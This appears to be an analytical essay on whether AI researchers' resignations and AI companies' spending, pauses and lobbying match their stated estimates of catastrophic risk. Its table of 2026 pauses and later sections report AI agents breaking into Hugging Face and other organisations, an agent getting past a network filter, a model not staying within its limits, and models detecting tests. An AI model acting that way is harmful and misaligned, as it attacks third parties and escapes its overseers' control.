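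Two people who still worked at Anthropic backed Coxon. Hubinger replied that Coxon was correct and personally estimated the risk from future systems at more than 10 per cent within a decade. Computertrends' *Výzkumník opustil Anthropic i celý obor AI* reports that he considered the risk from current models low. He thought Anthropic was trying its best, but said it did "not yet have a plan to solve alignment for superintelligence" and was not clearly on track to find one. Samuel Marks, who leads research there on overseeing AI systems, wrote that more senior employees are generally more concerned.

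Coxon told Mills (2026) in *Scoop* that he had been at Anthropic for four months and that employees' shares begin to vest (become theirs to keep) after six, so he left with none. "I no longer have anything to gain by juicing up Anthropic's valuation," he said.

Mills does not say what the shares were worth. If Anthropic had promised him $4 million over four years, with the first eighth due at six months, he would have given up all of it by resigning, but he would have had to stay for years to earn most of it. Leaving in September instead of November would have lost him $500,000 that he could have earned in two more months. Someone who was just tired of the job would probably have waited until November.

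He kept his shares in OpenAI, though. If frightening the public makes AI companies more valuable, as the marketing theory holds, his posts could have raised the value of those shares. If it makes them less valuable, his posts could have lowered it, adding to what he gave up by leaving. He also said he was leaving the industry, so he gave up the salaries that other AI companies would have offered him, which may have been a bigger loss than any fall in the value of his shares.

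Forlini (2026), in *An ex-Anthropic researcher claims AI could kill us all by 2030*, gives Coxon credit for the shares but complains that he produced no emails, named no dangerous project and proposed no law. The journalist Ian Krietzberg told her that Coxon had revealed no wrongdoing by either company. Coxon doesn't claim to have done so. He rejects the word "whistleblower" and told Mills that he had not seen Anthropic compromise safety. The lack of allegations limits how much the public can learn from him about the danger, but it is slight evidence that he was honest, because a person who only wanted attention would have been tempted to allege a scandal.

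### A stunt or a campaign?

Some critics thought the episode was a stunt to make Anthropic's products look powerful weeks before it sold shares. The timing fits, since the company was reportedly aiming for a listing in mid-October. Coxon also praised his former employer, telling WIRED that Anthropic was "far and away the most responsible player" of the two companies he had worked for, according to eWeek's *Anthropic Researcher Quits*. Mint says Hubinger replied in support within minutes, which would suggest that he knew what was coming. Stanciuc (2026), in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*, says he replied the following day. Both could be roughly right, because an evening in California is the next morning in Europe.

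The unvested shares are harder to explain if the resignation was a stunt. A company staging a resignation could have chosen someone whose shares had vested, or waited two months. It would also have had no reason to let its head of alignment research tell future shareholders that it had no plan for its central technical problem.

The events that followed the posts are also some evidence that the posts were not marketing. The Next Web's *AI researchers back an extinction warning as the Pentagon rejects it* reports that David Sacks said Anthropic's share sale must stop until somebody had investigated the claims. Altman then ruled out an OpenAI listing in 2026 and gave concerns about AI safety as the main reason, according to *כך הצליח ציוץ של חוקר בן 27 לדחות הנפקה של טריליון ד'* in the Israeli newspaper Globes, which acknowledges that he may have planned the delay anyway. These events are weaker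 evidence than the forfeited shares, because a marketing stunt can backfire, whereas Coxon could foresee losing the shares.

Newport doubts the marketing theory, but he is angrier about the episode than most people who suspect a stunt. In *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*, he argues that the real danger comes from one narrow kind of AI agent, which companies equip with hacking tools and leave running unsupervised for days. He thinks Anthropic and OpenAI could stop developing such agents and lose almost none of their expected revenue. Since they don't, he again attributes their conduct to futurist ideology. On his account, we should worry because the researchers mean what they say.

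Other critics thought that Coxon was sincere but that his resignation was part of a campaign. In *Jacob Coxon and the Effective-Altruism Media-Hacking Playbook*, Goertzel (2026), an AI researcher who thinks the fears are misguided, says he took the story at face value until his son looked into it. Goertzel reports that in 2021, before Coxon worked on AI models, he was a fellow at Newspeak House, a London residential college for people interested in technology and politics. The college has reportedly received money from funds linked to effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good it can and regards AI as one of the greatest threats to humanity. Coxon also reportedly received a scholarship of about $20,000 in 2022 from a foundation that supports the movement, though Goertzel could not confirm the amount. He concludes that a long-time doomer went to work at the big AI companies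 and then chose his moment to resign, but he still calls Coxon's fear "heartfelt".

The Stanford Review, a student newspaper hostile to the movement, reports in *INVESTIGATION* that the Wall Street Journal published an interview with Coxon 18 minutes before his first post. His account was less than a week old and had no followers. Within 15 minutes, three accounts had shared the posts, including those of Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher who now publishes AI forecasts, and the chief lawyer of Encode AI, a group that campaigns for AI regulation.

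Coxon planned the announcement, and people who agreed with him helped. In the Hindustan Times profile *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic*, he says he decided to leave on his own and then asked friends and AI safety people for advice. The details of the announcement don't show whether the decision came first. They are also almost no evidence about his sincerity, because anybody who gives up a job to warn the public will want the public to hear about it.

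The profile contains better evidence that he didn't join the companies to denounce them. At OpenAI he wasn't known as a campaigner, and a former colleague calls him a "normal researcher". A friend who thought pretraining was dangerous for the world once tried to persuade him to leave it, but he stayed. A committed activist is unlikely to have spent three years making models more capable, the work the movement fears most. He might have done it for credibility, but that would be a slow and strange way to gain it.

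Goertzel's facts weaken an inference many people drew from the headlines, that something Coxon saw inside the companies had frightened him. He had read Nick Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* at school, so he was worried about AI before he saw anything there. What he saw may still have changed how much the worry mattered to him. He says he used to assume that governments would slow AI down if necessary. By 2026 he was working with models that, he told Mills, can detect when people are testing them. So for most of his career he held roughly the belief he later resigned over, and kept building the technology.

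### Other people who paid a price

Kokotajlo's resignation is an even clearer test than Coxon's. When he left OpenAI in 2024, the company asked departing employees to sign an agreement never to criticise it, and told them that refusing could affect shares they had already earned. He refused, although his shares were reportedly worth about $2 million and, by his estimate, made up at least 85 per cent of his family's wealth. After journalists reported the terms that May, OpenAI said it would not take anybody's vested shares for refusing to sign.

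The relevant evidence is how much he expected to lose by refusing. If he thought there was an even chance that OpenAI would carry out its threat, he was giving up about $1 million to stay free to criticise it. He had already quit, so he was not trading the money for a better job or shorter hours. Someone who did not care what OpenAI did next would have signed. He told the New York Times soon afterwards that there was a 70 per cent chance of AI destroying or catastrophically harming humanity. His refusal doesn't confirm that number, because he might also have been angry or objected on principle to selling his silence. But it is hard to explain if he thought the danger was negligible.

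Hinton gave up much less. He left Google in 2023 at the age of 75, ten years after it bought his small company for $44 million. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet*, says he left specifically so that he could speak freely. Hinton later said that he left mainly because he wanted to retire, and that the wish to speak freely decided only the exact date. His departure is therefore weak evidence that his belief guided his career. He may have lost more in pride, since he told the New York Times at the time that part of him regretted his life's work.

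What people do after they resign also matters. Jan Leike, who led OpenAI's work on controlling superintelligence, left in May 2024, complaining that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products", and joined Anthropic within two weeks. Ilya Sutskever left OpenAI the same month and founded another AI company, which investors valued at $32 billion the next year. Both men may have sincerely thought that another company would handle the danger better. But someone who cared only about pay could have made the same move, so their resignations are much weaker evidence of belief than Coxon's.

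Mrinank Sharma, who led a safety research team at Anthropic, resigned in February 2026 and warned that "the world is in peril" from a set of connected crises, not only AI. He gave up a very well-paid career and hoped to study poetry, but his resignation isn't enough to infer a p(doom).

Robert O'Callahan, by contrast, gave his own work as the reason he resigned from Google. According to Mowshowitz, he thought AI was already moving too fast, and his team was designing chips to make it much faster and cheaper. He said he enjoyed the job and loved his colleagues. We don't know how much money he gave up, but he stopped doing the work he thought was harmful, as we would expect if his belief guided what he did.

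### People who stay, join or sign

Other people state alarming views and then take a job with the companies. In the week of Coxon's posts, OpenAI announced that Paul Christiano was joining the board of the non-profit foundation that controls it. He had just warned of a catastrophic loss of control in the very near term. The appointment fits about equally well whether or not he believes the warning. A sceptic will say that nobody who feared this would lend the company his good name, but a seat on that board is also one of very few positions from which an outsider who did fear it could help to stop a dangerous release. We will learn more if the company ever wants to release something he thinks is unsafe, because he will then have to choose between objecting and going along with it.

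Joe Carlsmith, whose six-premise estimate of the risk came to more than 10 per cent, now works at Anthropic. Holly Elmore, who runs PauseAI US, which wants an international treaty to pause the most advanced AI, calls him a sellout. "You don't get to be serious about safety and work at Anthropic," she tells Shapira in *Let's CALL OUT the AI Doom “Enablers” Joining OpenAI & Anthropic*. Her rule is too simple, since a person can consistently think that the risk is 20 per cent and that it would be 22 per cent without his work there. But it is fair to ask Carlsmith what Anthropic would have to do before he left.

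Hubinger and Marks are in the same position, along with many colleagues who have said less. Marks gave commercial pressure and the fear of less responsible competitors as reasons why companies keep building. Fear of competitors makes staying consistent with a high estimate of the risk. Commercial pressure would also affect someone who saw no risk, so to the extent that it explains why people stay, we can't infer what they believe from their staying.

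Hubinger did take some risk by admitting publicly, weeks before a share sale, that his employer had no plan for aligning superintelligence. An ambitious manager who thought the danger was imaginary would have had more reason to stay quiet. But Anthropic was already known for this kind of warning, and he could guess that it wouldn't treat him as OpenAI had treated Kokotajlo. His post is stronger evidence that he believed the warning than an anonymous employee's remark would be, but weaker evidence than a resignation.

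Signing a letter requires even less sacrifice. On 28 July 2026, after the attack on Hugging Face, employees of the leading AI companies published *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the US government to develop tools for deliberately slowing automated AI development. Lichtenberg counts more than 1,100 signatures, Nolan more than 1,300 and The Next Web roughly 1,400, perhaps because people kept adding their names. Because Anthropic co-founders and OpenAI's chief scientist signed, other employees risked little by joining them and might have found it more awkward to refuse. Signing did not require anyone to stop working. The Stanford Review treats the letter as the work of effective altruists because Encode AI helped with it, as did a group led by Page Hedley, the lawyer whose plan for a coalition of laboratories had failed at OpenAI in 2017.

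An earlier letter shows how much the sacrifice can vary. In June 2024, soon after the dispute over OpenAI's exit agreements, current and former employees asked for a protected way to raise concerns about dangerous AI. Mowshowitz covers the episode in *OpenAI #8*. The four signers who still worked at OpenAI all signed anonymously, evidently because they thought they would lose something by giving their names.

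The 2026 letter is still some evidence that its signatories believed their warnings. They asked for the tools for a slowdown that could bind their rivals as well as themselves, and their own shares could fall in value if the government acted. But they could sign knowing that the government might well do nothing.

### Pensions, children and pledged shares

Critics sometimes ask whether people who warn about extinction still save for retirement, and a few don't. Nate Soares told the Atlantic in 2025 that he doesn't because "I just don't expect the world to be around." Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, told the same reporter that he wasn't saving either, because by the time he could use the money everything would be automated, if people were still here. Musk said in January 2026 that nobody needed to worry about saving for retirement in ten or twenty years, because AI would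 make everyone so rich that it wouldn't matter. So the decision not to save doesn't show whether someone expects catastrophe or abundance.

Saving for old age doesn't show that somebody is insincere either, because a 10 per cent risk of catastrophe should hardly reduce how much they save. Suppose a 30-year-old has £100 to divide between spending now and spending in old age, and doubling her spending is worth the same to her in either period. If she is sure to reach old age, she should save £50. If there is a 10 per cent chance that AI will kill everyone first, old age counts for nine-tenths as much, and she should save 0.9 ÷ 1.9 of her money, or about £47. At a risk of 50 per cent she should save about £33, and at 95 per cent about £5.

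| Chance of extinction before old age | Amount she should save out of £100 |
|---|---|
| 0% | £50 |
| 10% | £47 |
| 25% | £43 |
| 50% | £33 |
| 95% | £5 |

Nobody could spot the difference between £50 and £47 in an individual's accounts. People also already live with a risk of this size. Roughly one in ten 30-year-olds in Britain will die before 65 from ordinary causes, and saving for a pension doesn't show that someone doubts that risk. Soares, however, thinks extinction is very likely unless governments intervene, so his choice roughly matches the table. His bet is sincere in the sense that he will be poor in old age if he is wrong.

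Having children is harder to analyse because people want them for so many reasons. Musk has more than a dozen, several of them born after he began to warn about AI, but he also believes that falling birth rates threaten civilisation. Altman's first child was born in February 2025. Neither case is much evidence of what the two men believe about the risk. A parent who puts it at 10 or 20 per cent still thinks that the child will most likely have a good life, and if the risk is the same for everyone, staying childless does nothing to reduce it. People in England and Wales went on having children in 1900, when about 15 per cent of babies died before their first birthday, though they had less choice about it than we do. Planning a large family would be harder to reconcile with a stated risk of 90 per cent within five years.

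In *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei wrote that all of Anthropic's co-founders had pledged to give away 80 per cent of their wealth. He connected the pledge with the danger that AI would concentrate wealth in a few hands, not with extinction. The pledge makes greed a slightly less likely motive for building AI, but it doesn't show how probable any of them thinks catastrophe is. The remaining 20 per cent would still make them extremely rich, and a pledge costs little until they carry it out. The timing of the gifts could be more informative, because somebody who expected a serious chance of disaster within ten years, and thought money could reduce that chance, would want to spend the money soon.

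### Who leaves and who stays

News coverage of researchers who resign over AI risk doesn't show how many equally worried researchers stay. Suppose 15 of a company's 1,000 researchers leave in a year, warning of catastrophe. Perhaps 300 of the 1,000 were that worried and one in twenty of them left, or perhaps only those 15 were worried and all of them left. The headlines would be the same, but nearly 30 per cent of the remaining researchers would share the leavers' fears in the first case and none would in the second.

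A senior researcher may have tens of millions of dollars in unvested shares, and a new recruit has far less. If Marks is right that senior people worry more, the most frightened employees also have the most to lose by resigning, so they would be underrepresented among those who leave. Coxon had been at Anthropic for four months when he left. We can't tell whether the people above him stayed because they were less afraid, because they thought they could make AI safer from inside, or because leaving would have cost them too much.

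Coxon and Marks both say that those who stay are afraid, and Marks is one of them. But Coxon was describing other people's private conversations, and Marks didn't say how many colleagues he had in mind. An independent organisation could anonymously ask every researcher at Anthropic or OpenAI for their probability of AI catastrophe and publish the answers, whatever they were. Resignations can't replace such a poll, however much the people who resign give up.

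## Whether AI companies spend and pause as their stated risks imply

A researcher who resigns can give up a salary and some shares, but a company decides far more, including how to use its computing power, when to release models and which laws to lobby for. If executives' estimates of the risk guide their companies, we should see some effect on these decisions. To recognise it, we need a rough idea of how much spending or delay a given risk would justify.

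### What removing the risk would be worth

In *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, the Stanford economist Charles Jones starts from the value of about $10 million that American regulators place on a life when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. At that value, if AI has a 1 per cent chance of killing everybody, removing the danger is worth $100,000 per person. That is more than a year of American output per head, which Stanford Graduate School of Business (2026) puts at around $86,000. If the danger is spread over two decades, Jones thinks the country could justify spending 5 per cent of its output every year on reducing it, depending on how well the spending worked.

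People often pay much less than this even for dangers they plainly believe in. Jones estimates that the United States gave up about 4 per cent of its output to fight Covid, a mortality risk of roughly 0.3 per cent. At $10 million a life, removing that risk was worth $30,000 a person, but the country gave up only about $3,400 of its $86,000 output per person. Governments also spend far less on deflecting asteroids than Jones's method would justify, although only 9 per cent of American adults told Pew in 2023 that NASA shouldn't do it. So a company can spend much less than the formula justifies and still believe in the danger.

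The formula also breaks down at the probabilities that AI leaders give. It implies that removing a 25 per cent risk would be worth $2.5 million a person, or 29 years of output, which nobody could pay. Growiec and Prettner (2026), in *The Economics of p(doom)*, ask instead how much an imaginary planner who cares about all of humanity would pay to remove the risk. They find that even a low probability of catastrophe would justify substantial spending on safety. If nobody could eliminate the risk, the planner might prefer not to build the technology.

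Their result depends on whether there is a limit to how good wealth can make life. Suppose a good life today is worth 100 and the best life money could buy is worth 125. A gamble between the best life and death is then worth taking only if the chance of death is below 20 per cent. If extra wealth made life better without limit, a rich enough future could justify almost any risk. Growiec and Prettner think a limit is more realistic, but they find the planner would pay a great deal for safety in either case.

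A company would rationally spend far less than this planner, because it bears only a small part of the loss. Anthropic was worth about $1.5 trillion when it sold shares to the public in November 2026, according to UA.News' Chinese-language article *六周的暂停期与“上限”限制*. Suppose a safety project would cut the chance of catastrophe by one percentage point. Anthropic's shareholders would value the project at $15 billion if they counted only the value of their shares. The 340 million people in the United States, at $100,000 each, would value it at $34 trillion, over two thousand times as much. The law doesn't close this gap, because nobody could sue after an extinction, and after a smaller disaster a company can't pay out more than it owns.

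Low spending on safety is therefore weak evidence about what a company's leaders believe, but it does show whose losses they take into account. Anthropic and OpenAI are both public benefit corporations, whose directors may weigh other people's interests against profit, and both say they work for humanity, so outsiders have reason to compare them with the planner.

### Safety's share of the computing power

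Computing power is an AI company's scarcest resource, so the share given to safety research is a fair measure of how much the company cares about safety. In July 2023 OpenAI promised a fifth of the computing power it had secured by then, over four years, to a new "superalignment" team that would work on controlling AI far more capable than people. According to Tech Brew, The New Yorker later reported that the team got only 1 to 2 per cent, on the oldest hardware, and OpenAI dissolved the team.

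The promise was smaller than it sounded because it covered only 20 per cent of the computing power OpenAI had in July 2023. If OpenAI had 100 units then and 2,000 four years later, the 20 units it owed the team would be 1 per cent of the total. The four years had barely begun when Jan Leike resigned from the team, so OpenAI could still have delivered more later, but dissolving the team made this much less likely. OpenAI's leaders may have believed in the danger when they made the promise, or wanted to attract researchers who did. In either case, the belief was too weak to make them divert computing power from products. In a later interview with the New Yorker, Altman distanced himself from much of the traditional thinking about AI safety.

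Anthropic reported that in a sample week in July 2026, about 6 per cent of the computing power it used for AI research went to safety, or 12 per cent counting only research carried out by AI. Soni's *Anthropic says Claude now leads a quarter of work* reports that the company called these figures conservative because it counted work that helped safety and capability equally as capability work. In 2024, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio and his colleagues asked for at least a third of research budgets to go to safety and ethical use, several times the share Anthropic reported.

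The 6 per cent also leaves out the computing power that serves customers. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a company that uses 45 per cent of its computing power to serve customers. If Anthropic did the same, safety would get about 3 per cent of the total.

Gan's model gives some idea of how much a larger share of computing power for safety could reduce the risk. The company starts with 5 per cent of its computing power on safety and 50 per cent on making its AI models more capable. The danger rises as the models improve, but safety research builds up knowledge that reduces all later danger, so early research helps most. If the probability of catastrophe is 25 per cent when the company changes nothing, it can cut this to 14 per cent by moving computing power from customers to safety, mostly at the start. Customers lose the equivalent of about two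 months' service over a year and a half.

An executive who believed in a 25 per cent risk and accepted Gan's assumptions should find this very cheap. Gan says that the numbers come from a scenario built on people's judgments of risk, and the gain depends on how well computing power improves safety. Wang and Soni (2026) report in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing* that Anthropic told investors the returns on its safety investments were unclear. If the company is right, its leaders could believe in a large risk and still see little point in spending much more. But it would then be hard to explain why they expect to build the technology safely.

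Anthropic also said that it had to divide limited funds between computing power, staff and safety. Mowshowitz calculates from its filing that it still had $131 billion of the $141 billion it had raised, so money was hardly the constraint in 2026, though it had committed to spend about $800 billion on computing power in the future. Chips were the scarce resource, and Anthropic chose to use most of them for purposes other than safety.

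The draft prospectus that Wang and Soni describe did not disclose how much Anthropic spends on safety research. Even so, Reuters called the figures from July one of the most detailed public views of how a leading company develops AI. A competitor that publishes nothing avoids this criticism, although it may well spend less on safety research. Anthropic's post *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* adds that the numbers would probably change if companies agreed to slow down together, so Anthropic evidently expects to choose a different balance while it is racing than it would under such an agreement.

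### Promises to stop

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy sets out the safeguards that increasingly powerful models need. In the original 2023 version, the company promised to pause if its safeguards fell behind its models. It rewrote the policy in February 2026 and dropped that promise, so that it would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over its competitors.

Anthropic's reason was that if a careful company stopped alone, less careful ones would set the pace. Marina Favaro and Jack Clark of Anthropic repeated the argument in June. According to The Statesman's *Anthropic reveals 80% of its code is now written by Claude*, they wrote that a pause by one company would mainly change which company led, and that a useful pause would need several well-funded laboratories in different countries to stop under the same conditions.

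Under the decision rule, this is a good reason not to pause alone. But Anthropic also had less careful rivals in 2023, so it could have made the same argument then. It may have hoped that other companies would copy its promise. Some did publish similar policies, but Anthropic could not force them to comply. The promise may also have been easy to make when Anthropic would not have to keep it soon, and expensive to keep by 2026, when the company had tens of billions of dollars of revenue to lose.

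Amodei's estimate of the risk doesn't explain why the company weakened its promise. He gave 10 to 25 per cent in October 2023 and 25 per cent in September 2025, so his number stayed about the same or rose. Either he had become more convinced that stopping alone would not help, or the company had more to lose by stopping, and outsiders can't tell which from the new policy.

OpenAI has also left itself ways out of its safety commitments. Its safety framework allows it to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards. When Microsoft invested in 2019, Amodei, who then worked at OpenAI, made the charter's promise to stand aside for a more careful project his main safety demand. According to Tech Brew, he found out as the deal closed that Microsoft could veto a merger with any such project. The promise stayed in the public charter, but OpenAI could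 no longer keep it without Microsoft's consent.

### What prompted the pauses of 2026

In 2026 both companies did hold back some of their work.

| Company and time | What it held back | What had happened |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, February to June | Release of its Mythos model | No public incident |
| OpenAI, August | Some training of its latest models, for two weeks, and its largest planned training run until 28 August | Its agents had broken into Hugging Face |
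| Anthropic, August | Outside cybersecurity tests and its riskier training environments, for several weeks | Its models had broken into three organisations during tests |
| OpenAI, September | Other training, testing and tool use of its most capable models | An agent in training had got past a network filter and queried an outside chatbot |
| OpenAI, September | The planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | In internal tests the model did not reliably stay within the limits set for it |
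| Anthropic, November | The start of training for its next model, by at least six weeks | No incident, according to Amodei |

Most of these decisions followed a specific failure. Changes in p(doom) did not prompt any of them, since Amodei's public estimate had hardly moved in three years and Altman generally avoids giving one.

But a person who sincerely believed in the risk might also wait for an incident before pausing. A doctor who thinks a drug has a one in ten chance of damaging the liver may still prescribe it, order regular blood tests, and stop the treatment if a test comes back bad. Most people who give a high p(doom) think the worst danger will come from future systems, so for them the attack on Hugging Face was an early warning, like a bad blood test.

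A company that worried only about lawsuits would have paused as well. Breaking into other people's computers is usually a crime, and OpenAI soon faced questions from the Senate and the Federal Trade Commission. If a company that believes in the danger would pause after such an incident with probability 0.95, and one that does not with probability 0.85, the likelihood ratio is about 1.1. Somebody who began at even odds that the company believes in the danger should move only to 53 per cent.

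The companies' next actions are more informative. News reports such as *David Sacks says Anthropic’s Dario Amodei wants a ‘DMV for AI’* (Kahn, 2026) described OpenAI's August pause as a response to the Hugging Face attack. The company restarted its largest run on 28 August, and on 20 September another agent escaped its restrictions. So the two-week pause had not fixed the problem, though OpenAI could not have known this in advance. It then stopped much more, with no end date, and said that it would resume only when it was confident in additional safeguards. A company concerned mainly with bad press might have done the same, because reporters had just learned that its agents had also probed government websites.

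GPT-6.1 Astra is better evidence, because OpenAI acted on internal tests that outsiders had not seen and gave up the revenue from a new model. But its lawyers would probably also have advised against releasing it. After a summer of break-ins, a company that released a model it knew exceeded its own limits would have had a very weak case in court.

Altman called the Hugging Face hack "the first security incident that I have felt very viscerally", according to Transformer's *The AI slowdown is coming*. He had signed a statement about the risk of extinction three years earlier. He may have believed in that risk all along without feeling it, which would fit the way OpenAI treated its superalignment team. If so, the incident led him to act on a belief he had mostly talked about, and OpenAI changed its plans, at least for a few weeks.

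Anthropic's decision to hold back Mythos is harder to attribute to an incident. According to Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker*, a very sceptical account of Anthropic's warnings, Amodei wrote on X in October that the company had held the model back for about four months and had probably given up "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead". That lead was among the most valuable things the company had, and someone indifferent to the danger would have been reluctant to lose it. But Amodei was defending his record when he wrote this, and a company might also restrict a model that is good at hacking because it fears lawsuits if criminals use it.

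### Amodei's offer to slow down

On 12 September 2026, four days after Coxon resigned, Amodei (2026) wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI companies must improve their models more slowly. He had changed his mind because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI, a process called recursive self-improvement, and because the Hugging Face attack had shown him what a more capable group of agents might do.

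Amodei also explained why he had not wanted to slow down in 2023. He thought models were then too weak to teach researchers much about the dangers, so companies would not have known how to use the extra time. He now thinks models are very informative and that spending an extra year or two on alignment could "greatly reduce the risk".

Amodei's plan had three steps. First, each company would let independent evaluators work inside it with access like an employee's. Second, companies in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress. Amodei wanted the US government to waive its competition laws to allow the agreement on speed. Third, democratic governments would try to reach an agreement with authoritarian ones. Anthropic committed itself only to the first step. Infobae's *El CEO de Anthropic escribió lo mismo que el investigador que renunció* (2026)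 argues that Amodei agreed with Coxon about everything except the remedy, because outside evaluation is a way to check what a company does, and slowing down always depended on somebody else.

We should expect a conditional offer like this from a developer who believes the "better us than them" argument, but a developer who did not believe in the danger might make it too. Suppose two companies each get 2 if they both race and 3 if they both slow down, while a company that slows alone gets 0. If racing past a rival that has slowed brings 2.5, because the winner fears what it would build in a hurry, each company will gladly slow as long as the other does. If it brings 5, each company does better by accepting the deal and then cheating. The public offer is the same in both cases, but a company that planned to cheat would not want evaluators in its offices, so the evaluators are more important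 than Infobae acknowledges.

METR was among the first to test this access. It could give its main conclusions about risk in its *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), but Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic said the evidence could help other AI developers go faster. This reason is plausible, and Amodei had said that the company could remove sensitive information but not findings it disliked. Anthropic also allowed METR to disclose that the cuts were required. Even so, readers have to trust METR's conclusions without seeing most of its best evidence. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thinks that neither Anthropic nor OpenAI, which had matched the commitment, has given evaluators the full access it promised.

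A joint slowdown could also be good for the companies' business. In *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test*, Alberto chooses to take Amodei's worries at face value, but points out that Anthropic and OpenAI dominate the most advanced AI. An agreement to slow down could keep them ahead. Reed Albergotti, an editor at Semafor, argues that each new model costs far more than the last, so a joint slowdown would make it easier for investors to see how the companies could make a profit. UA.News reports his view and also reports that Jensen Huang, whose company sells AI chips, sees no need for a slowdown.

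On 30 November, eleven days after Anthropic's shares began trading, the company went further than its September offer. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) set out principles for legislation and described steps Anthropic was taking without waiting for its rivals. Anthropic had moved the start of pretraining for its next model from November to January. Mynavi News' *Anthropic、次期AIモデルの事前学習を6週間以上延期 CEOが規制の5原則を提唱* (2026) reports that Anthropic had also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and related work and was moving more than a hundred others. The company would also wait 14 days after training a model that advances the state of the art before using it for research on making the next one more capable.

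Amodei said that no safety incident had caused the delay, according to UA.News' *A six-week pause and a “cap” on superintelligence* (2026). The delay is therefore some of the best evidence that a belief about future danger changed what a company did. It also counts against Mowshowitz's reading of the prospectus, which is that Anthropic would slow down only if everyone did.

Anthropic had already told investors about the delay in October. According to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic IPO filing reveals month-long AI training pause and security failures* (2026), the reason it gave them was to protect its models and intellectual property from theft. A company with no fear of extinction would want that protection too. Amodei's essay gave improving alignment as a further reason. Both reasons may be true, but the one that shows concern about catastrophe appeared in the essay.

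Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original schedule or will see when training starts. The writer accepts that the company moved something, because a false statement in a prospectus carries legal risk, but notes that it kept releasing products. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after the September essay, and new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. The company also decides for itself when its safeguards are good enough to start training.

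Mowshowitz reports that Anthropic's revenue grew by 45 per cent in the third quarter, to $16.8 billion. If all later growth continued at that rate but came six weeks late, revenue in any future quarter would be about 16 per cent lower, which is a rough upper limit on the cost of the delay. The real loss should be much smaller, because existing models keep selling and smaller research projects continued. Investors were not alarmed, and the shares rose by 16 per cent on the day of the essay, although index funds had to buy them that day for unrelated reasons.

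Six weeks is also short compared with the extra year or two that Amodei argues would greatly reduce the risk. It is about a ninth of a year. He could reply that a longer delay by Anthropic alone would only let others pass it. He has said that the company will wait longer if its safeguards aren't ready in January, so we will learn more from what it does then.

Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states might build the technology first, that its benefits are great, and that companies can build it safely. A halt that bound every country would remove the first reason, and Mowshowitz would like Amodei to say whether he would support one. If he would not, he is accepting some risk for the sake of the benefits as well as because of his rivals. Amodei says Anthropic would stop if it came to believe that nobody could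 build AI safely, but he doesn't say what test result or probability would persuade him.

### Which laws the companies wanted

We can test the theory of regulatory capture against the bills that AI companies supported and opposed. An early case was California's SB 1047, a 2024 bill that would have required developers of models costing more than $100 million to train to take precautions against catastrophic harm. The state could have sued developers that did not. Very few start-ups could spend that much, so the rules would have applied mainly to the largest companies.

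OpenAI, Google and Meta opposed SB 1047, California's 2024 AI safety bill. OpenAI argued that it would drive talent out of the state and that Congress should regulate instead. A year earlier, Altman had asked the Senate for an agency to license powerful models. If he had wanted regulation to keep out competitors, he had less reason to oppose this bill, though he may have wanted an agency he could influence more easily. Musk supported the bill. Anthropic asked for changes that weakened it, including removing most penalties for conduct that hadn't yet caused harm. After lawmakers adopted many of these changes, Amodei told Governor Gavin Newsom that the benefits probably outweighed the costs, though he wasn't certain. Newsom vetoed the bill, partly because it covered only the largest models.

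Anthropic's lukewarm support for the bill doesn't fit regulatory capture very well, but it doesn't show great alarm either. Someone who put the chance of catastrophe at 10 to 25 per cent might have been expected to support a flawed bill more enthusiastically, but might also have worried that a bad first law would discredit later ones.

The following year Anthropic endorsed California's SB 53, which became law. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents, and it protects employees who raise concerns. OpenAI lobbied the governor to accept compliance with federal or European rules instead. The heaviest duties apply only to companies with more than $500 million in revenue, so the law does little to protect Anthropic from start-ups, though it may give the company an advantage over large rivals that disclosed less. Anthropic was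 already publishing most of the required information, so complying required little change. Mowshowitz complains that Anthropic wrote one document to comply with SB 53 and keeps another, the Responsible Scaling Policy, "for real".

SB 813, another Californian bill from 2025, came closer to what the capture theory predicts. It would have let state-approved private bodies certify AI developers, giving those developers some protection in court. Large companies can afford certification more easily than small ones, and the protection is worth more to companies with more to lose from a lawsuit.

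New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027, resembles SB 53 and also concentrates on large developers. Brockman and the venture capital firm Andreessen Horowitz funded a political group that campaigned against the act's sponsor, while Anthropic gave $20 million to a group that supports candidates who favour AI regulation. OpenAI did not make Brockman's donations, but its president was funding opposition to a politician who wanted large AI companies to disclose their plans for preventing catastrophe. Anthropic's donation is better evidence that it supports regulation than a press release, because the company could have backed SB 53 without spending money.

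The companies have also disagreed about whether federal law should override state law. In March 2025 OpenAI asked the White House for relief from the many state bills on AI. CNA's *Anthropic CEO says proposed 10-year ban on state AI regulation 'too blunt'* reports that in June Amodei opposed a Republican plan to ban state regulation for ten years and asked for a national transparency standard instead. He argued that companies might stop voluntarily disclosing their safety tests as their models became more powerful. A company that only wanted fewer rules would have had no reason to oppose the ban.

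In October 2026 the public learned that Anthropic had been promoting a draft federal bill in Congress. According to UA.News, one of the company's main lobbyists then publicly promised to revise it, including its treatment of state laws. Amodei wrote the next month that federal law should mostly set a minimum, that states should be free to go further in most areas, and that complying with the new rules should not protect companies from lawsuits. Mowshowitz agrees with him on state laws and lawsuits. But given the order of events, Anthropic could have asked for something weaker in private and changed its position after the leak.

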